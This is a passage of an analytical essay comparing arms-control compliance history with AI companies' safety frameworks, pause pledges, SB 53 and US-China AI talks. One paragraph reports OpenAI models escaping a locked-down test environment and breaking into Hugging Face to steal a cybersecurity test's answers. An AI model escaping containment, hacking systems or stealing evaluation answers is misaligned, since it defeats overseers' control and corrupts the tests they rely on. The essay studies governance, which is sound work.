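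In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It was not certain that the model had reached that threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report described in its framework. It checked the model's activity only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm.

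The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby violating California's SB 53. OpenAI denied this and pointed to a note in the system card, where it had described the framework's wording as ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

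The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. Its entry on cybersecurity includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and a separate entry requires a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. But the phrase appears in the description of the risk, and the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. Most readers would probably conclude that the safeguards were mandatory. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, listed the requirement with the word "probably".

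OpenAI's factual claim, that the model lacked long-range autonomy, was weaker than its textual one. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that a US government institute found the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This finding suggests that a cautious company would not have ruled out long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove the model had it. OpenAI had applied the High label because it could not rule out the danger, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

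This is a case of reinterpretation, and the timing counts against OpenAI. OpenAI announced its reading in the same document as the model's release, when the stricter reading would have required it to delay the model or limit its internal use. It promised to clarify the wording later.

### After the Hugging Face hack

New evidence on the argument about autonomy came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a locked-down test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

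Several experts thought the models had also reached the Critical level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

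Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough to meet the first test. Whether they met the second depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how novel the attack was. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after a review.

On 7 August OpenAI went further with another model, Astra, which was still in development and had not taken part in the hack. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It tightened security, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as only High.

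This was a bigger sacrifice than publishing a document, and it is evidence against the view that companies always ignore their thresholds when the stakes rise. But OpenAI paused only some of the work, while the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. The announcement does not make clear whether the new controls met that standard. OpenAI also made the announcement less than three weeks after disclosing the hack, while under intense scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed to the decision.

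### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

Anthropic kept a fairly demanding promise before it dropped a much more demanding one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 as the baseline. The policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

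In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model required it. Anthropic added programs that scan conversations for weapons-related content and block it, and used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. The scanning required a moderate amount of extra computation and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

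Anthropic had first made two of its promises easier to keep. In 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the part of this commitment that required defining the tests for the next level in advance. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic also pointed out that the new policy still described the abilities that would require ASL-4. The new policy did not include the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised.

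About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The company explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by tricking it than by obtaining stolen weights.

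That reasoning is plausible, but the timing makes it look as if Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, says some staff had understood the old standard to cover employees with authorized access to the weights. He thought meeting it on that reading was unrealistic in the time available. Outsiders who saw only that Anthropic had met its standard in May would not have known that the standard had changed. Still, the main safeguards against weapons misuse were real and went beyond what the company was sure its policy required.

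### The end of the pause pledge

The promise to pause was always weaker than many people believed. The table shows how it changed. It is based partly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies, published by the research group GovAI.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If its models outgrew its ability to apply the required safeguards | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
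| October 2024 | If it lacked adequate safeguards | A rival had reached the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | If it could not make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained | Applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead |
| February 2026 | If its safety measures fell short of its competitors' | Applies only if all leading competitors have strong safety measures |

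In the 2023 wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Most readers took this as a firm promise, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown whether it was dangerous in practice. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more hostile to regulation. Third, one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. RAND, a policy research organization, had described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

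In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky adds that Anthropic staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the next threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to stop work, perhaps for years. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions. But if he is right about the pressure, a threat of severe consequences can make a company's reports about its own models less honest. The Biological Weapons Convention had a similar problem, since the Soviet Union could not have made an honest declaration without admitting a huge violation.

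He had been pushing for the change for about a year and preferred to make it before Anthropic reached the thresholds. He thought waiting until the last moment would have sent other companies a worse signal. Anthropic changed the rule openly, through its board, before it was due to apply, so the company did not breach its own policy. But the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic can point to the clause that let companies' approaches evolve, but if that clause allows companies to drop the central promise, the promise was only weakly binding.

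Mowshowitz acknowledged that Anthropic had successfully introduced ASL-3, but wrote that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one Anthropic would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards and now had to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it used only internally.

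Anthropic lost some trust but faced no official penalty. It amended the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the change log in a later version.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index treated these changes as part of a wider retreat. According to Axios, its reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

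Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The panel included several researchers and advocates who were already very worried about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks. Other experts might weigh the same evidence differently, so the grades are best treated as informed opinions. Mistral complained that the method penalized companies that release their models' weights, which lets customers add their own controls. The finding on pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' views, at least for Anthropic, whose published policies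 show the change.

The index also gives little support to the claim that companies that kept the easy Seoul promise, to publish a framework, were more likely to keep the hard one. All four companies that the reviewers accused of retreating had published frameworks. xAI published late and then broke its own rule, but Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, rewrote its most demanding rule. Mistral published no framework, so it had no published threshold to violate.

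### From promises to legal duties

Governments turned parts of these promises into law while the companies were revising them. The table lists the main duties, as described by Gallagher and by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about their compliance |
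| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it accept similar obligations |

The EU code is voluntary to sign, but it helps companies meet duties under the EU AI Act. The act's requirement that leading developers adopt a safety framework took effect in August 2025.

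This partly supports Wildeford's view of voluntary pledges as a stage on the way to regulation. Anthropic also counts the spread of the basic idea to other companies, and then to lawmakers, as a success of its policy. But the American laws mostly let each company decide what its framework contains. They require the company to have a framework and follow it, but don't require the framework to include a pause.

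Companies responded by writing separate documents for the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy. The compliance framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both SB 53 and the EU code. It defines its top level for cyberattacks almost the same way the Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level. But where the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development, the Frontier Governance Framework lets the company approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

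These duties are binding but shallow, in the terms Downs and his colleagues used for treaties. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still have promised very little. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, defends the light approach, arguing that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write them, but wants an independent body to do it, as one does in accounting.

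The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was the first prominent test of SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan's July article, which revisited the dispute, mentioned no fine or lawsuit. No company is publicly known to have been penalized for breaking its safety framework under the New York law or the EU code either.

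Even a successful case might not deter a large company. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine. But a fine of this size is much smaller than the cost of delaying a major model. In March 2026 the White House also proposed overriding state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

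### Weak enforcement or competition?

Competition is the better explanation for the retreat from pause pledges. Anthropic's leaders gave it as a reason, and Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. This explanation is convenient for the companies because it shifts the blame to rivals. Anthropic also concedes in its new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

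The history of the frameworks is stronger evidence than these statements. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a narrow exception in case rivals were reckless, and the company widened it in October 2024. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on other companies adopting similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The companies were preparing for competition before any of them had broken a pause pledge without consequences, and Anthropic began before the Seoul deadline had passed.

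Weak enforcement is a better explanation for the smaller lapses. Google could have held the new Deep Think for a week and released it with its documentation, and xAI could have delayed a coding model or written an exemption into its rule. Both would probably have been more careful if they had expected a serious penalty. But this doesn't establish a precedent effect, because the companies may never have expected a serious penalty. xAI missed a deadline without penalty and then committed a more serious breach, as the impunity claim predicts, but a company that cared little about its promises from the start would have behaved the same way.

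There is some reason to worry that companies will copy each other in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund feared that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to do so. The rewrite can't have prompted the exceptions that Google and OpenAI wrote a year earlier, though it may have influenced later changes. No company is known to have cited xAI's breach or Google's late reports as a reason to relax its own rules.

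Punishing the companies that missed the February 2025 deadline would probably have produced more frameworks. But pausing a year later would have put Anthropic at just as great a competitive disadvantage, because its rivals could still have continued. Government inaction contributed to the retreat, by Anthropic's account, but mainly because no law required every leading company to stop at the same point.

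## The cases compared, and what carries over from states to AI companies

The eight cases run from 1919 to 2026. The table compares what each party did early on with what it did once it had more to gain by breaking its word or more to lose by keeping it. The last column gives the best explanation that doesn't depend on how others handled the early breaches.

| Case | Early conduct | How others responded | Conduct when stakes rose | Strongest rival explanation |
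|---|---|---|---|---|
| German disarmament | Late disarmament, hidden weapons, secret training abroad | Ultimatums and occupation, then mostly tolerance | Open rearmament from 1935 | Hitler took power intending to conquer territory |
| Notice of exercises | Full Soviet notices until 1979, then vague ones; later, implausibly low Russian troop numbers | Complaints without penalties | Moscow accepted inspections in 1986 but invaded Ukraine in 2022 | Gorbachev and Putin had very different aims |
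| ABM Treaty | Small lapses in the 1970s, then an illegal radar | Private complaints, then refusal to conclude START | Moscow demolished the radar and made START's cuts | Gorbachev wanted a treaty, and the radar mattered little |
| Biological weapons | Moscow filed every report, while many harmless states filed none | Very little, then reminders and training | The secret Soviet program continued | Soviet leaders expanded the program before the ban existed |
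| Nuclear safeguards | Iraq passed its inspections; North Korea signed late and made a false declaration | Little scrutiny of Iraq; threats and then aid for North Korea | Iraq planned a rush to a bomb; North Korea froze its plutonium plants for eight years, then tested a bomb | Both apparently wanted a bomb before anyone caught them cheating |
| INF Treaty and New START | Russia tested a banned missile but kept New START | Complaints, then American withdrawal from the INF Treaty | Russia deployed the missile but largely kept to New START's warhead limit | New START suited Russia and the INF Treaty did not |
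| White House pledges | Companies met just over half the items on average | No penalty | Unknown, since the 2026 accord's first deadlines are weeks away | None needed yet |
| Seoul commitments | 12 of 20 companies published a safety framework | Bad publicity | Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges, and xAI broke its own rule | Competition |

How well each case fits the three claims is a matter of judgment, and these ratings simplify a lot.

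| Case | Screening | Impunity | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German disarmament | Fits in part | Fits in part | No evidence |
| Notice of exercises | Fits in part | Fits in part | No evidence |
| ABM Treaty | Counts against | Unclear | No evidence |
| Biological weapons | Counts against | Mostly counts against | Counts against |
| Nuclear safeguards | Fits in part | Fits in part | Counts against |
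| INF Treaty and New START | Counts against | Fits in part | No evidence |
| White House pledges | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Seoul commitments | Mostly counts against | Fits in part | No evidence |

No case clearly fits any of the claims. The impunity claim has the most support, partly fitting five cases. In each, a party got away with a breach and then did something worse, but the rival explanation in the first table could also explain this. The screening claim partly fits three cases and has little support in four others, mostly because governments and companies kept some promises and broke others. The imitation claim has the least support. Officials and campaigners often fear that others will copy a breach, but no onlooker in these cases is known to have cited someone else's small breach as a reason for its own.

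### How the choice of cases skews the count

These counts don't show how often small breaches lead to large ones, because the cases are not a random sample. Historians write about disasters, and campaigners cite the disasters that came with an early warning. Suppose that 1,000 small breaches went unpunished and that a grave breach followed 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 became famous, along with only 10 of the other 950, someone who knew only the famous cases would find that a grave breach followed 80% of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

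Uneven detection also skews the count. Only a lost war and a few defectors revealed that the clean records of Iraq and the Soviet biological program were false. Other clean records may be false too, so some apparent successes may be failures. But exposed violations become famous, which may make honest compliance look rarer than it is.

The cases also overlap. Moscow is the main party in four of the six arms control cases, and the same few companies dominate both AI cases, so the eight cases provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones would.

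The record is different for less dramatic promises. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores how well the leading industrial democracies keep the promises they make at their summits. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports an average of 78% across all subjects. The group chooses which promises to assess, but it doesn't choose them because they failed spectacularly.

### When early conduct was informative

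Early conduct was most informative when a dishonest party would have found the promise hard to keep. The Soviet Union could file false reports on its biological facilities without giving anything up, so its perfect reporting record meant little. In 1993 North Korea refused to show inspectors its waste sites, where an inspection could have proved its declaration false. That refusal was much better evidence than its late paperwork.

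Iraq had lied about its nuclear material at little risk. By the time North Korea made its declaration, lying was riskier because inspectors had much better ways to detect it.

It also mattered whether the party broke its commitment deliberately. Denmark's missing reports on biological facilities were evidence of neglect at most. Russia must have acted deliberately when it split its missile tests into two kinds that each looked legal. Still, a deliberate breach was mainly evidence of how the party would treat that particular agreement. The Soviet Union disguised the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking station, but later signed and carried out START.

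Correcting a breach was often a better sign of later compliance than denying it. Russia gave no notice of its troop concentration in the first Chechen war, but it eventually conceded that the rules were relevant and reported its forces in the second war. Some states, however, corrected their breaches only while they were under pressure. Germany cooperated in 1925 while Allied troops stayed near Cologne, but it was exporting arms again within a year of their departure.

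Changes in government or incentives probably mattered most. Brezhnev's record predicted Gorbachev's conduct poorly, as the Weimar ministers' record did Hitler's. Even under a single leader, Russia broke the treaty it resented and mostly kept the one it valued. Early conduct is therefore most useful for predicting how the same people will treat a similar promise when they have about as much to gain as before. Campaigners want to predict conduct when much more is at stake, which is close to the opposite case.

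Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors, particularly as they tend to change together. For example, Gorbachev's government adopted new aims, accepted inspections and corrected an old breach within about four years.

### Company by company

Companies allow a somewhat better comparison, because many made the same promises at about the same time. Ten signed both the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments. The table lists them with their scores from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and adds xAI, which did not sign the 2023 pledges. The last two columns come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded only five of these companies, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

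| Company | Score on 2023 pledges | Published a safety framework by end of 2025 | Weakened a pause pledge by mid-2026 | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
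| IBM | 53% | Only a summary of its practices | Not graded | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes | Not graded | Not graded |
| Inflection | 37% | No | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes, six months late | None reported | 0.65 |

At first sight, keeping one easy promise predicts keeping another. Ten companies signed both the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments. The eight of them that published a full framework had averaged 67.5% on the 2023 pledges, and the other two had averaged 45%. Of the ten that signed only the Seoul commitments, four published a framework.

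Nationality explains that second gap at least as well. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine foreign ones. The American nine include xAI and Magic, which had not signed the 2023 pledges. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one by late 2025. American companies may have faced more pressure from journalists, customers and their own staff.

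The index scores also seem to support screening, but only weakly. Among the four companies with both a 2023 score and an index score, the order is the same except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. A random 2026 order would match the earlier one at least this closely one time in six. Both measures also reward companies for publishing things, and ten of the index's 37 indicators are about sharing information. The match may therefore show mainly that the companies that shared more information in 2023 still do.

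The 2023 scores don't help predict which companies would keep the hardest promise, the pledge to pause, because all four scored companies weakened theirs. The scores are not much better at predicting behavior in individual disputes. OpenAI had the highest score but later chose a lenient reading of its own rule on internal safeguards. Anthropic scored almost as well and applied stricter safeguards than it was sure it needed, but then dropped its pledge to pause. xAI has the worst record of the five, but it had no 2023 score, so its case can't show whether a low score would have predicted that record.

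Many of the companies also gave up an early promise not to do military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed such bans between 2024 and 2026. Yet concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans led Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, and it lost the contract. Within a short period, then, the same company dropped one costly commitment but kept another. A company may also know little about whether customers respect its limits. According to the index, when reporters asked about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use was within Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

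### Law, rewriting and speed

AI companies differ from states in ways that affect all three claims. Most obviously, a company is subject to a government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The government has since lifted the restriction on Fable 5. By comparison, the Security Council took more than three years to impose sanctions after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

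The order was about national security and did not punish a broken pledge, but it shows how fast a government can act against a company when it wants to. This makes the impunity claim somewhat more plausible for companies than for states. Governments that fail to punish a nuclear power may be unable to, whereas a company whose broken pledge is ignored by the American government can reasonably conclude that officials don't much mind.

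Companies can also rewrite their own promises. A state usually needs the other parties' consent to change a treaty and normally has to give notice before leaving one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four months' notice for leaving a future AI treaty, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke chose this figure because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so signatories would have time to respond to a new rival. Under the Seoul commitments, a company has to explain its changes publicly but needs no one's consent and has no notice period. A company that keeps rewriting its rules can have a perfect record of following them, so an observer judging its reliability has to compare the old rules with the new ones as well as the rules with its conduct.

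The stakes also rise much faster for AI companies than for states. Sixteen years passed between the Treaty of Versailles and Hitler's announcement of conscription, but only nine months between Anthropic's release of its first model under stricter safeguards and the end of its pause pledge. A change of leadership is therefore a weaker rival explanation, since the same executives are usually still in charge when the company has to keep the harder promise. But outsiders also have a very short record to judge by, and the next model may create temptations unlike any in that record.

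Imitation is a more serious worry for AI companies than the count of cases suggests, because some of them have already said they may copy their rivals. Several safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do without them. One of the index's reviewers described the general rule as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if many well-funded companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. Under such a deal, one company's breach could allow all the others to resume.

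### Promises between governments about AI

Governments have made low-stakes promises to one another about AI as well, but there is almost no evidence on whether they keep them.

In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. States that endorse it agree that military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. Forty-seven states had endorsed it when Vergun wrote *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections, so outsiders have no reliable way to tell which armed forces follow it.

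American support for this kind of text did not last. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part endorsed it, as Pandey reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026). Delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The American refusal suggests that the earlier endorsement was weak evidence of American policy three years later, although declining to sign a new text doesn't breach an old one.

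Broader AI summits have produced similar reversals. China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, did not sign the one in Seoul in 2024, and signed again in Paris in 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Britain, which hosted the first summit, and the United States rejected the Paris statement.

The best-known promise between the two leading AI powers dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement was not really an exchange of promises, because neither side's policy depended on the other's and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. If they are right, keeping the promise requires no change from either side and is little evidence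 of whether they would keep one that did. Nobody outside the two governments can check whether they keep it, since that would mean examining how each country controls its nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi have since gone further, at least in words. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the dialogue was due to meet by November. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the account carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention a session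 of the new dialogue. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The dialogue and the incident channel are better tests than the statements about human control, because outsiders can see whether officials meet, and each government will know whether the other reports its incidents.

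Only the G7's promises on AI have compliance scores, and those scores cover four commitments out of more than a hundred. Kirton reports average compliance of 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects, and concludes that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But one of the four commitments was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and every government got full marks on it.

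Later results are slightly lower. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Canada, giving each member 100% for full compliance, 50% for partial compliance and 0% for none. Two of the 20 were on AI, one to help small businesses adopt it and the other to use it in energy supply. Members averaged 88% on each, compared with 80% overall. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to produce a roadmap with minimum standards for trade in critical minerals. That promise was one of the more specific ones, and governments couldn't keep it just by continuing existing programs. Downs and his colleagues would expect high scores on vague AI promises, and those scores are weak evidence of how the G7 would treat a promise to limit AI.

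### Arms control as a model for AI

Proposals to build trust over AI through small steps predate most of these promises. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on such steps with people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), propose crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up closely resembles these ideas.

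Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They have no verification or enforcement, and they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries. But they could reduce the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding turns into a conflict. By that standard, the Soviet record of giving notice of military exercises is fairly encouraging, since the notices were useful in ordinary times even though they revealed little about Soviet intentions towards Poland.

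Experts disagree about whether these talks should lead to stronger commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that set some limits on both countries' AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks far too much. They want technical experts to share how they test and control models, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. Limits on releasing models could come later, after the talks had restored some trust. They blame the failure of an earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, partly on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

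Their plan starts small, but it would teach each side little about whether the other keeps its promises, because neither government would make any. The meetings could still show each side whether the other shares useful information, which might be enough to decide whether to try a modest exchange of promises next.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. AI companies and governments would probably face the same problem if they tried to share details of their safeguards.

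Several writers doubt that the analogy is very useful. Kevin Klyman, who helped score the White House pledges, and Raphael Piliero note that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment. They and others add that private companies do much of the work on AI. Stewart stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect, and Sepasspour stresses that it is developing quickly and unpredictably. Boudreaux and colleagues note that experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. The United States and China may need a similar understanding about AI before they can agree to serious limits.

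Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, for example by showing that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but a weaker defence of using eight cases, six of them about weapons, to predict how a company will behave.

Verification may be the most important difference. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will be harmless, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince all experts. An AI agreement could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training.

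*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a more optimistic view of such agreements. It argues that inspectors would face many problems familiar from nuclear treaties, such as protecting secrets, watching companies as well as governments, and counting items that have civilian uses. It predicts that states would be less willing to pay for verification because they gave AI security a low priority, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

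Even a treaty with good verification might lack strong penalties. Finke considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO that limits the computing power used to train AI. Some researchers hope signatories could hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and shut it down after a violation. Finke assumes they couldn't, in which case the main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to their reputations. Signatories would then care a lot about early conduct, but a government that planned to cheat later would also have good reason to keep its early promises.
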